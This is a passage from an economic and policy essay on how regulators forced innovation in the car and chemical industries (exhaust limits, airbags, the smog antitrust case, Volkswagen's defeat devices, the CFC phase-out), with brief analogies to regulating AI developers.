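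The industry fairly objected that California's test procedure was easier than the EPA's, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that nobody had shown the system would work with the larger engines in most Americans' cars. But the results received enormous publicity while Congress was debating whether to postpone the limits until 1985. The schedule Congress adopted in 1977 fell between California's proposal and what the industry had hoped for.

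Volvo had its own reasons to go first. Rising Swedish wages and a strong krona were making its cars expensive in America, so it chose to compete on technology. It was also too small to expect any influence in Washington, and it probably had little to lose from strict limits that its larger rivals would find harder to meet. Dexter concludes that the limits might well have been much weaker without foreign competitors, because nobody would have shown that mass production was practical. Counting only the three big American companies would therefore understate the competition they faced.

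### Why catalyst suppliers did much of the inventing

GM and Ford spent heavily on converters, yet Dexter finds that companies outside the car industry developed most of the core technology. Engelhard, a metals company, supplied the catalyst for Volvo's system, and the German parts maker Bosch supplied the fuel injection, the electronics and the sensor.

Expertise is part of the explanation, because designing a converter is mainly a problem of chemistry and precious metals, and catalyst makers had already worked on oil refining and on exhaust from mining machinery. Their incentives also differed from the carmakers', since they had no other car products that a converter might displace and stood to enter a very large market if the government kept the limits. But to win that market, they had to persuade regulators that the technology was ready while their own customers were saying it was not.

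Engelhard took that risk in 1972, when it told the EPA that one of its converters had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and could probably last the required 50,000. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, replied that the test had used unusually clean petrol and oil. Later that year Engelhard announced a successful 50,000-mile test. Ford repeated its criticism and added that Engelhard had not followed the official driving cycle. By then, however, Ford had contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters for 1975–77 from Engelhard.

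Chrysler switched to another supplier, Universal Oil Products. Engelhard officials said Chrysler was punishing them for publicly contradicting it, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Dexter suggests that Engelhard could risk the quarrel because it was large and profitable in other markets. Universal Oil Products was smaller and more dependent on its customers, which may have made it a more attractive partner. An outside company that tests AI models could face similar pressure if the developers are its main customers.

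Suppliers also gave the regulator a source of evidence other than the carmakers. When the EPA considered whether to postpone the 1975 limits, it had data on 500 test vehicles, including 116 run by catalyst and reactor makers. The suppliers' data were especially valuable because the 1969 settlement had arisen from claims that the carmakers had conspired to delay emission controls.

### The laggard problem

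By 1972 Ford appeared to be ahead of GM. It had concentrated on converters with platinum-type metals, which the EPA considered most effective, while GM had mainly tested cheaper metals. The danger of being ahead was one of the main concerns of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) when it reviewed the EPA's refusal to postpone the 1975 limits in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

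The judges thought the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use its power to stop GM, Ford or Chrysler from selling cars that exceeded the limits, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. If one of the three companies failed to meet the limits, the government would probably relax them to whatever that company could achieve. If Ford had already equipped its factories for the stricter limits, it would then be selling worse cars than a competitor that had done less, because the devices of the time tended to reduce fuel economy and acceleration and made engines more likely to stall.

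This is the laggard problem. Unlike the ratchet effect, it makes a company hold back because someone else's failure would loosen the standard.

An EPA official had defended the refusal to postpone the limits by arguing that it would be the easier mistake to correct. The agency could relax the limits later if nobody could comply, but it could hardly take back a postponement if the technology turned out to exist. The judges replied that a late relaxation would hurt the leader. They preferred a postponement early enough for every company to plan around.

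A hypothetical calculation shows how the problem depends on the number of producers. Suppose a company that prepares for a strict standard gains 50 if the government enforces it and loses 30 if the government relaxes it. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of enforcement is above 30/80, or 37.5%. Suppose also that the government will relax the standard if any indispensable rival fails, and that each rival succeeds independently with probability q. With k such rivals, the chance of enforcement is q^k. Preparing is then worthwhile only if q is above 37.5% with one rival, about 61% with two, and about 78% with four.

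Adding producers therefore makes the problem worse as long as the government needs every one of them. In an industry of fifty firms, it could let one fail, and the problem would largely disappear. A shared supplier also helps, because companies that buy the same device are more likely to succeed or fail together. Engelhard, for example, was soon supplying both Ford and GM.

The judges also doubted the EPA's forecast that all three companies could comply. Only one of the 500 test vehicles had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. The EPA had adjusted the results for wear, lead in petrol and differences between prototypes and production cars. Its forecast rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical GM car. Because GM had done little testing of the best type of converter, the EPA had combined the emissions of a GM engine with the performance of converters used mainly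 on Fords. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for advice, had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

The companies had to show that they could not comply, but once they produced test results, the D.C. Circuit expected the EPA to justify any prediction that contradicted them. The court thought a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken postponement, since the Academy expected a one-year delay to have only a small effect on total pollution. It sent the case back to the EPA, which granted the postponement in April 1973. This is an awkward precedent for any regulator that relies on companies' own tests, because a company that tests less leaves the regulator with less evidence that the company could do better.

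International Harvester, which made light trucks, asked for a suspension of the 1975 limits for its vehicles alone. The EPA pointed out that the company could then sell cheaper, better-performing trucks than competitors that had complied. The court refused and instead held that the limits did not cover any company's light trucks.

The judges' fears did not fully come true. Later in 1973, Ford asked Congress to freeze the limits while GM defended converters, and GM fitted them to all its 1975 cars. GM, the supposed laggard, had caught up within about two years, and it had a private reason to do so because converters saved fuel. The laggard problem is likely to be worst where safety makes the product less attractive, as it might if an AI developer's safeguards made its model refuse more requests from ordinary customers.

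### The airbag rule

Airbags come closer to what the judges had described. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the final version of its Rule 208, partly because only 25–30% of motorists wore seat belts. The rule required passive protection, which works without any action by the occupant, for front seats from July 1973 and for all seats from July 1974. Formally, it was a performance standard. A dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall had to avoid certain injuries in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles an hour. But the Secretary of Transportation had already made clear that he expected carmakers to use airbags.

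GM took the lead on airbags. According to Lee and colleagues, it installed them in 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests in 1973, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the supplier Eaton and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models. But in October 1971, NHTSA had accepted an alternative, the interlock, which prevented a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Ford chose the interlock and postponed airbags.

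GM sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, even though those cars did not need the unpopular interlock. It stopped offering them in 1977 and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule. NHTSA's concession had left GM with an investment its rivals had avoided. Weak demand also mattered, as did concern that an inflating airbag could injure someone sitting in the wrong position.

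NHTSA cancelled the passive protection rule in 1981 under the Reagan administration. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation and told the agency to review the case for airbags. NHTSA reinstated the rule in 1984, and it covered 10% of 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and every car from 1990. Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them the next year. A 1991 law required driver and passenger airbags in all cars built from September 1997, 24 years after the first deadline, and in light trucks a year later. The law specified airbags, which turned what had been a performance standard into a design standard.

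John Graham, who wrote a history of American car safety, attributed the revival in the late 1980s mainly to customers who had become more willing to pay for safety. But the reinstated rule was taking effect in the same years, so regulation may also have contributed, though it is hard to say how much.

### What the patents can tell us

To test whether the exhaust limits led to more invention, Lee and colleagues collected 2,098 successful US patent applications that companies filed for emission control technology between 1970 and 1998. They searched by keyword and patent class, and read the abstracts to exclude irrelevant inventions, such as catalysts for power plants. They dated each patent by when the company applied, because the patent office takes longer to grant some patents than others.

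Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s and declined from the middle of the decade. It stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then rose again as Congress tightened the limits in 1990. To test the connection, Lee and colleagues estimated a model of roughly this form:

expected patents = exp(baseline + b × compliance cost a year earlier + other factors)

Compliance cost is the estimated cost of the emission devices on cars, used here to measure how strict the rules were. The other factors include the total number of car patents. The model has a separate b for each of seven periods, and a positive b means that higher costs went with more patents. In the table of main results, "weak" means significant only at the 10% level, and "n.s." means not significant even at that level.

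| Patents filed by | 1970–73 | 1978–81 | 1990–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.061 | −0.009 | 0.003 |
| Carmakers | 0.078 | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Suppliers | 0.056 | n.s. | 0.002 |
| US firms | 0.040 | n.s. | 0.001 |
| US firms, allowing for foreign firms' patents | 0.025 (weak) | n.s. | n.s. |

The effect is positive after the two major tightenings. It turns negative around the time Congress postponed the limits in 1977. Lee and colleagues suggest this may also be because the industry had already invented most of what it needed. The positive results for 1970–73 and 1990–93 remain when the model allows for fixed differences between the 15 companies with the most patents.

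Lee and colleagues also argue that the much larger value of b for 1970–73 shows that stricter limits produced more invention. This inference is doubtful because the model uses the same baseline for 1970–73 and 1990–93, so each value of b roughly reflects the rise in patenting divided by the cost of the devices. If the devices had cost $40 a car in the first period and $800 in the second, the same rise in patenting would make the first value twenty times as large. Lee and colleagues also assumed that costs stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, so companies can hardly have been responding to changes in cost in those years. The timing of the two surges is better evidence than the size of b.

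Their companion study of exhaust and safety patents has a similar weakness. When Lee and colleagues used a single coefficient for the whole period, compliance costs predicted safety patents (0.356) but not exhaust patents (−0.085, not significant). They explain that the 1980s, when exhaust rules hardly changed, hid the effect in the other two decades. That is plausible, but it means the exhaust result depends on how one divides the years. Among safety patents, the link with compliance costs was strong for airbags (0.907) and not significant for seat belts, a much older technology.

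Suppliers filed 1,153 of the exhaust patents and carmakers filed 954, in a count that seems to start in 1968. The suppliers' patents were also spread across many more companies. The ten leading suppliers filed only 42% of them, while five carmakers filed 84% of the carmakers' patents. The mandate on a concentrated industry therefore drew inventions from many companies outside it, which supports the idea that the number of potential innovators can matter as much as the number of producers.

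The evidence that American rules gave American firms an advantage is weaker. Foreign firms filed an average of about 40 exhaust patents a year, compared with 28 by US firms. When the model accounts for foreign patents, only the 1970–73 effect remains, and it is weak. It disappears if the model uses average costs over the previous three years. Four of the six leading US firms were suppliers, not carmakers. Lee and colleagues describe these results as partial support for the Porter hypothesis, but that seems to overstate the evidence.

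Carmakers with larger shares of the US market filed more exhaust patents. This fits the case in which the regulator commits in advance. But patents do not show whether total research increased, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work on emissions may have displaced other projects.

### Credibility or complexity

In a 2002 conference paper that Lee and colleagues discuss, David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the different outcomes to the regulators' credibility. The EPA needed an act of Congress to delay its deadlines, whereas NHTSA could delay its own rule, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA. Gerard and Lave assume that the industry could develop suitable technology in time in both cases, since converters were on sale by 1975 and airbags by 1973.

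Lee and colleagues object that making a device work well takes more than introducing it. Carmakers and suppliers have to develop a complex system together, and they argue that one has to examine the technology itself before blaming the regulator.

Both explanations have some merit. The two rules did differ in credibility, but less than it sounds. The head of the EPA could grant one-year suspensions of the exhaust limits without Congress, and Congress also gave way repeatedly. Even so, carmakers got five or six years of delay on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, compared with 24 years on airbags.

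The companion study's patent data fit the credibility explanation quite well. Adjusted for compliance costs and general trends in car patents, the number of airbag patents was unusually high from 1971 to 1973, when the first deadline was near, and unusually low from 1974 to 1988, after the rule had begun to weaken. If technical difficulty had been the only obstacle, companies would have had reason to keep working on airbags.

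Yet airbags seem to have been the harder problem. A converter was a separate component that chemical companies could design and test largely on their own. An airbag had to detect a crash and protect people of different sizes in different positions without injuring them. As late as 1998, Congress ordered NHTSA to reduce the danger that airbags posed to infants and children. The regressions can't settle the matter because they use patent counts, which don't measure how complex the inventions were or how well suppliers and carmakers worked together.

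The EPA also made its standard easier to meet. It ordered refiners to supply nearly lead-free petrol and let carmakers replace the converter once in 50,000 miles. NHTSA had no comparable way to make airbags safer or more popular. The two explanations probably reinforced each other. A hard technical problem gives companies a better argument for delay, and they have more reason to make that argument to an agency that can grant a delay.

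### A sceptical assessment in 1977

Some observers at the time saw even the exhaust limits as a failure. In *Regulating the Automobile*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Heywood, Jacoby and colleagues (1977) judged the attempt to force technology by the goals of 1970 and concluded that "it has not worked". Emissions from the 1978 models were still far above the limits for 1976, and it was unclear whether carmakers would ever meet them. In July 1977 companies were preparing to build cars that would be illegal to sell under the existing law, because they correctly expected Congress to change it. Heywood and colleagues called this "a crude feedback mechanism", in which the government postponed the limits whenever jobs were at risk. But they acknowledged that the pressure had led to large investments in control technology and that new cars were much cleaner than in 1970.

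They were right about the deadlines but too pessimistic about the technology. By early 1978 GM had decided to put three-way converters on all its American cars from the 1981 model year. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, and the original limit for nitrogen oxides in 1994, 18 years late. By 2001 new cars had devices that could remove more than 95% of all three pollutants. A study that ended in 1977 would have concluded that the mandate had failed, which is a reason to be cautious about judging AI rules that are only a year or two old.

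Heywood and colleagues also criticized how the EPA certified cars, and later success did not answer this criticism. The EPA tested a few specially prepared prototypes, which professionals drove through a cycle meant to resemble traffic in downtown Los Angeles. Ordinary cars had worn parts and were serviced by indifferent mechanics, and some owners disconnected the emissions equipment. Requiring a particular durable device might have helped, but the government would then have had to develop the technology and prove that it worked. Under a performance standard the carmakers did that work, but they only had to pass the test.

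## Agreements and test-cheating among carmakers

A few large producers can also respond to a standard without making the investment the regulator hoped for. They can agree to hold back, or build products that meet the standard only during the test. In 1969, the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back. Three German carmakers later admitted to a similar agreement, and Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to cheating on emissions tests.

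### The smog case of 1969

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under antitrust law. It claimed that since at least 1953 they had conspired to eliminate competition in pollution controls. According to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the complaint also named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators, but not as defendants. Judge Anderson (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association*, sets out four alleged agreements, each of which could have weakened a reason to invest.

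| Alleged agreement | How it could reduce investment |
|---|---|
| Develop all pollution controls on a non-competitive basis | A company that found a better device would gain no lead over the others |
| Value outsiders' patents jointly, and insist that all the companies get terms as good as any one of them got | An outside inventor couldn't play one carmaker off against another, so it could expect a lower price |
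| Install devices only on an agreed date, which the companies allegedly postponed three times | No company would show regulators early that a device worked |
| Limit publicity about research | Regulators would not learn what was possible |

The companies had agreed in 1953 to research the problem together, and in 1955 to license their pollution patents to one another. Each company could use whatever the others discovered, so none could gain much by discovering something first. Copying discouraged innovation in Puller's model for the same reason. S. Smith Griswold, the head of air pollution control in Los Angeles, complained in 1964 that the arrangement had guaranteed that "no manufacturer would break ranks".

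Some of the evidence concerned a device that feeds unburned petrol vapour from the crankcase back into the engine. GM's version cost car buyers $5 to $10, and all cars had one starting with the 1963 models. The Justice Department said the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait. The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a history of the case, says that engineers had known the principle since the 1920s, and that when Ford publicised an early exhaust converter in 1957, the other companies rebuked it. When competition from outside inventors pushed the carmakers to fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models, they used engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957. If that is right, a lack of technology can explain only part of the delay.

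The carmakers denied wrongdoing and said they had cooperated to make faster progress. The government had encouraged them to work together, and Chrysler warned that the lawsuit would "inevitably inhibit" such work. No court decided who was right. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, and that the companies would not accept any settlement that admitted liability. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records that an appeals court later dismissed related lawsuits by 22 states and others. Even without a conspiracy, the companies might have done little, because for most of the period no law required exhaust controls and few customers would have paid for them.

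### What the settlement banned

The settlement of October 1969, a consent decree, prohibited the alleged agreements and required the companies to license their shared patents to anyone free of charge. For ten years, it also barred them from exchanging trade secrets, unpublished company policy or unpublished technical information about pollution controls, and from filing joint statements with regulators about emission standards.

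In 1978 the government asked the court to extend both bans. Its argument, as Anderson summarises it, resembled the theory of raising rivals' costs. Customers won't pay more for a cleaner car, so a carmaker does research mainly for the chance to find a breakthrough, persuade the regulator to require it and sell licences to its rivals. That incentive exists only if the companies don't fully know one another's progress. If they exchange information, each can slow its research to the pace of the industry "laggard". Joint statements make this easier, because regulators rely on the industry's own estimates of what is possible. The appeals court took no position on the government's argument.

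Events in the 1970s fit this account fairly well. GM told Congress that catalytic converters were ready while Ford was asking for a freeze on emissions standards, a public disagreement that a joint statement would have prevented. But Congress passed the strict exhaust limits only a year after the decree, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the ban on sharing.

The ban also had a drawback. It left what Vinsel calls an "information vacuum", which the EPA filled with its own technical assessments and a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975. The EPA could do this because it had technical staff and the carmakers had to make their case to get a suspension. A regulator with neither advantage might have been better off with a biased joint report than with no report.

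By 1979 the district court thought circumstances had changed. Research had become expensive, fuel economy had become a national concern, and the Justice Department itself had approved a deal for GM to give Chrysler two prototype emission control systems. The court refused to extend the bans, but the appeals court told it to reconsider. In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the carmakers to let the bans lapse. Judge Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.*, set the agreement aside because the department had not followed the procedure required by law, which included explaining the change and inviting public comments.

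The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still barred carmakers from agreeing to delay devices or to withhold their individual views from regulators, but it let them do joint research and file joint statements. They had to send the Justice Department copies of certain agreements, such as any that limited publicity or covered future patents. These terms lasted five years. Disclosure replaced much of the original prohibition, which seems reasonable if the officials who receive the agreements can understand them.

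### The German carmakers' agreement

In the European case, an emissions standard was already in force. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on this technology between 2009 and 2014. They had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached an understanding about how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each company could therefore be fairly sure that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so.

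The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part, unlike the American companies in 1969. The decision was the Commission's first against a cartel based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market division, and the Commission reduced the fines because this kind of case was new.

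The agreement shows a weakness of performance standards when there are few producers. The legal limit gives companies an obvious level at which to stop competing. Immunity for the first company to confess discourages such agreements, since every member has to worry that another will confess first.

Some of the companies' cooperation was lawful. The Commission did not object when they standardized the design of the filler neck, discussed the quality of AdBlue, or jointly developed software for dosing it. The companies could share tools and make their products compatible, but could not agree on how well the products would perform. By the same reasoning, AI developers in talks on an industry standards body could probably agree on how to run a test, but should not agree on how much testing to do or how far to exceed the required result.

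### When joint research helps

The earlier example with three firms can also show when joint research is likely to help. If the firms set up one laboratory to develop the safety method and share the result, all three can comply at a cost of 6 per unit instead of 10.

| | The regulator imposes the standard anyway | The regulator imposes it only if the method exists |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit without the method | 506 | 625 |
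| Each firm's profit with the shared method | 552 | 552 |
| Change for each firm | +46 | −73 |

If the regulator will set the standard whether or not the method is found, the shared laboratory is a good investment. When research costs 30, each of the three firms pays 10 instead of the 30 it would spend developing the method alone. But if the standard depends on the discovery, all three firms are better off if their laboratory never finds the method. The same laboratory could therefore speed up research or stop it, depending on whether the firms believe the regulator will act without the discovery.

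This makes the American arrangement of the 1950s look more suspicious than Ford and Engelhard's joint work on catalysts in the 1970s. California's 1963 law required exhaust controls only once practical devices existed, so the carmakers had an incentive not to develop any. By the time Ford and Engelhard were working together, Congress had set emission limits and deadlines. Joint research also carries less risk when it includes a supplier that wants to sell the result.

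### Cars that recognised the test

Heywood and colleagues complained in 1977 that carmakers only had to pass an artificial test. Software later made this problem much worse. In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so its sensors give readings that are rare on the road. A defeat device uses these readings to recognise the test and weakens the emission controls at other times.

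Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, which improved fuel economy and performance. Other suspected defeat devices used different signals. Testers found that an Opel Zafira met the emissions limit when only its front wheels turned, as they would on rollers, but emitted at least twice the limit when the rear wheels turned too. Opel denied using a defeat device.

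Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving three diesel cars in ordinary traffic with portable analysers connected to their exhaust pipes. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study expecting to show that modern diesels were clean. Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025) point out in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* that the discovery was therefore partly luck.

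The EPA and California's air regulator then spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen, which admitted to the software only after the regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of installing the software in about 480,000 cars, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The judges in the 1973 exhaust case had thought the EPA would never stop one of the three big American carmakers from selling cars. Volkswagen sold far fewer cars in the United States than they did, which made the threat believable. A regulator that depends on a handful of AI developers might find it harder to make a believable threat.

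On-road tests soon showed large gaps in many other cars. The German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe measured these three, all with diesel engines made by Audi.

| Car | Limit (milligrams of nitrogen oxides per km) | Measured on the road | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Panamera | 180 | 1,498 | 8.3 |
| Audi SQ5 | 80 | 441 | 5.5 |
| Porsche Cayenne, after an official software update | 80 | 191 | 2.4 |

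High emissions on the road don't prove that a company cheated. European rules let carmakers reduce emissions controls in some conditions, such as cold weather, to protect the engine, and the official test was undemanding. Engineers who know exactly how a regulator will test a car can tune it for the test without any secret software. On-road tests, which are now mandatory in the European Union, make this harder because traffic and weather vary. If a law prescribed a fixed set of test questions for AI models, a developer could similarly train its model on questions like them.

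### Cheating as a substitute for innovation

Guo and colleagues built a model of two carmakers that can innovate, cheat or do both. The regulator announces a standard, and each firm decides how much to spend on research, which may fail. Once both firms know the results, each decides whether to switch on a defeat device. The regulator then inspects the cars, and the firms compete on price.

A device that escapes detection saves the whole cost of compliance. A firm that gets caught has to pay both that cost and a penalty. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if

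chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × cost of compliance

Successful research lowers the cost of compliance, which reduces the temptation to cheat. But a firm that expects to cheat has less to gain from research, because it can avoid much of that cost anyway. Guo and colleagues therefore call cheating and innovation substitutes.

In the paper's numerical example, the regulator catches 70% of cheats. Compliance costs a firm 1 if its research succeeds. If its research fails, compliance costs another 3, and each car costs more to make. The investment levels in this table follow from the paper's equations.

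| Penalty | When a firm cheats | Investment in research | Chance that research succeeds | Chance that a firm cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Always | 0.37 | 21% | 100% |
| 1 | If its research fails | 0.48 | 26% | 74% |
| 1.85 | If its research fails | 0.63 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | Never | 0.63 | 31% | 0% |

Raising the penalty from 0.4 to 1.85 increases investment by about 70%, but most firms still try to cheat and about one in five succeeds. A slightly higher penalty stops the cheating and hardly changes investment. A regulator that saw research budgets rise could therefore easily conclude that its standard was working before the cheating had stopped.

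Detection matters at least as much as the penalty. The original example's 70% detection rate is optimistic, given that Volkswagen's device went unnoticed for years. If the regulator caught only 10% of cheats, it would need a penalty of about 39 to stop all cheating, compared with about 1.86 in the original example, and firms would invest nothing at any penalty below 9. Having few producers helps, because a regulator that finds one device can feasibly check everyone else's products. The model assumes that it does so. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA expanded its testing and later accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in more than 100,000 vehicles.

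Stronger enforcement reduces investment in one range of penalties. If both firms' research fails, each may want to cheat only if the other does not, so they cheat some of the time. A higher penalty makes them cheat less often. Failure is then less costly, because each firm is less likely to lose sales to a cheating rival, and so both have less reason to invest in avoiding it. In the numerical example this happens only for penalties between about 1.856 and 1.858, which gives little reason to avoid strict enforcement. The effect could matter more where failed research makes each car much more expensive to produce.

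Volkswagen's history is consistent with the model, although Guo and colleagues do not test this statistically. The chairman of its supervisory board said engineers decided to cheat in 2005 because they could not find a solution within the available time and budget. This resembles a firm that cheats when its research fails. Yet the company reportedly kept the cheating device even after developing better technology, as a firm would if it expected little risk of a serious penalty.

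The effect of competition on investment depends on how good the firms are at research. As their cars become more alike, firms whose research will probably fail generally invest more, while firms that are better at research invest less. The model has only two firms, so it can't show what would happen with a third or fourth.

Guo and colleagues also ask whether firms would promise not to cheat if the regulator could verify the promise. At a penalty of 1, each firm earns 6.67 if neither promises and 6.30 if both do, so they prefer not to promise. At a penalty of 1.85, each firm would earn 6.298 if both promised, compared with 6.232 if neither did. But a firm can earn 6.302 by refusing while its rival promises, so neither promises. For AI developers, this suggests that voluntary promises not to game a safety test may fail even when every company would gain from keeping them, unless a regulator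 makes them binding on all companies.

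## Chemical makers and the phase-out of CFCs

The big American carmakers fought the exhaust limits of 1970, but a dominant producer doesn't always oppose a strict rule. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs are cheap, stable chemicals that don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade, but in 1986 it called for a worldwide limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making them.

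EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* records that the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half the 1986 level by 1998. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000.

### DuPont's change of position

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked the government to wait two or three years for that research. Some of its customers acted sooner, including Johnson Wax, which made household products and gave up CFC aerosols in 1975. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols by 1978. Many European governments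 refused to follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They also had spare capacity, which kept prices flat in real terms for more than ten years.

DuPont had meanwhile begun to look for substitutes, and spent some $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. But manufacturers stopped this research around 1981. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, explains that they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new rules. The Reagan administration opposed further regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences soon lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%.

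British scientists then discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont changed its position in several steps.

| Date | What happened outside DuPont | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | EPA officials said only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating | Two of its scientists modelled growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario |
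| September 1986 | A lobby group of American CFC producers and users changed its position | Called for a worldwide limit on emissions |
| September 1987 | Governments signed the Montreal Protocol | Supported the treaty, but said the science didn't justify an immediate cut |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere | Announced within days that it would phase out CFCs |

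DuPont also restarted its research on substitutes in 1986. It committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. Most candidates were close relatives of CFCs. HCFCs contain less chlorine and so do less damage to ozone, while HFCs contain none. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* reports that DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989.

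### How other producers responded

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Once governments had signed it, though, the leading producers all declared their support.

The producers then cooperated on testing but competed on almost everything else. Thirteen of them set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. Atochem also started a research programme with Allied-Signal of the United States. ICI, the main British producer, moved quickly into HFCs, while DuPont and Atochem expanded both HFCs and HCFCs. The most important race was to make HFC-134a, a replacement for the refrigerant CFC-12. In 1988 observers didn't expect commercial production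 before 1993. A year later DuPont planned to start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

Germany's largest CFC producer, Hoechst, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. It ended production in 1994, before any other chemical company. CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of its revenue, so it had little to lose by stopping, and Greenpeace was campaigning against the company.

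### Did DuPont expect to profit from substitutes?

DuPont had good commercial reasons to want a limit on CFCs. They had become a low-margin product that it sold to large customers at heavy discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's planned substitutes were projected to sell at five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Making the substitutes also required complex plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small producers out. Buyers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

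Producers' revenue depended heavily on the price of the substitutes. In a hypothetical case where customers replaced only 40% of their CFCs with substitutes, revenue would double if the substitutes sold for five times the old CFC price, but fall by 20% if they sold for twice the old price. The substitutes also cost more to make, so profit would rise less than revenue.

DuPont's statement of September 1986 supports part of this explanation. The company wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives needed to commercialise substitutes, and that with those incentives, substitutes could be available in volume in about five years. DuPont understood that it needed regulation to create the market. Its support for the treaty also depended on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage from it.

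There is less evidence that DuPont already had a substitute its rivals lacked. Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes and compared them with those on other industrial chemicals. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua argues that if companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents would have jumped as soon as governments signed.

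This is good evidence that the industry still had much work to do, but it doesn't rule out that DuPont was hiding a few inventions, since those might not show up in the industry's total. Some of the patents also had little to do with refrigerators or foam, including one of the most cited, which was for an asthma inhaler. The result still held, though, when Dugoua gave more weight to patents that named a substitute more often.

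DuPont may simply have expected to win the race because it was good at research. But it was only months ahead of ICI, so any attempt to raise rivals' costs would have hurt mainly small producers, especially in developing countries. A limit could also benefit all the established American producers by making CFCs scarce. The Federal Trade Commission noted in 1988 that, under the EPA's plan, existing domestic producers would receive all the permits to make CFCs. Congress later imposed a tax that captured some of this gain.

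### Did it follow the science or the threat of American rules?

DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the March 1988 decision. The timing is consistent with the executives' account, and one of DuPont's scientists sat on the panel whose findings prompted the decision. But managers had already worked out the commercial consequences in 1986, so they may not have needed to discuss them again.

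Scientific evidence is a weaker explanation for the change in 1986. DuPont's September statement didn't mention the Antarctic ozone hole. It said that computer models predicted no significant change in total ozone for several decades, and justified a limit by saying that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. ICI and Atochem had access to the same research but did not call for a limit.

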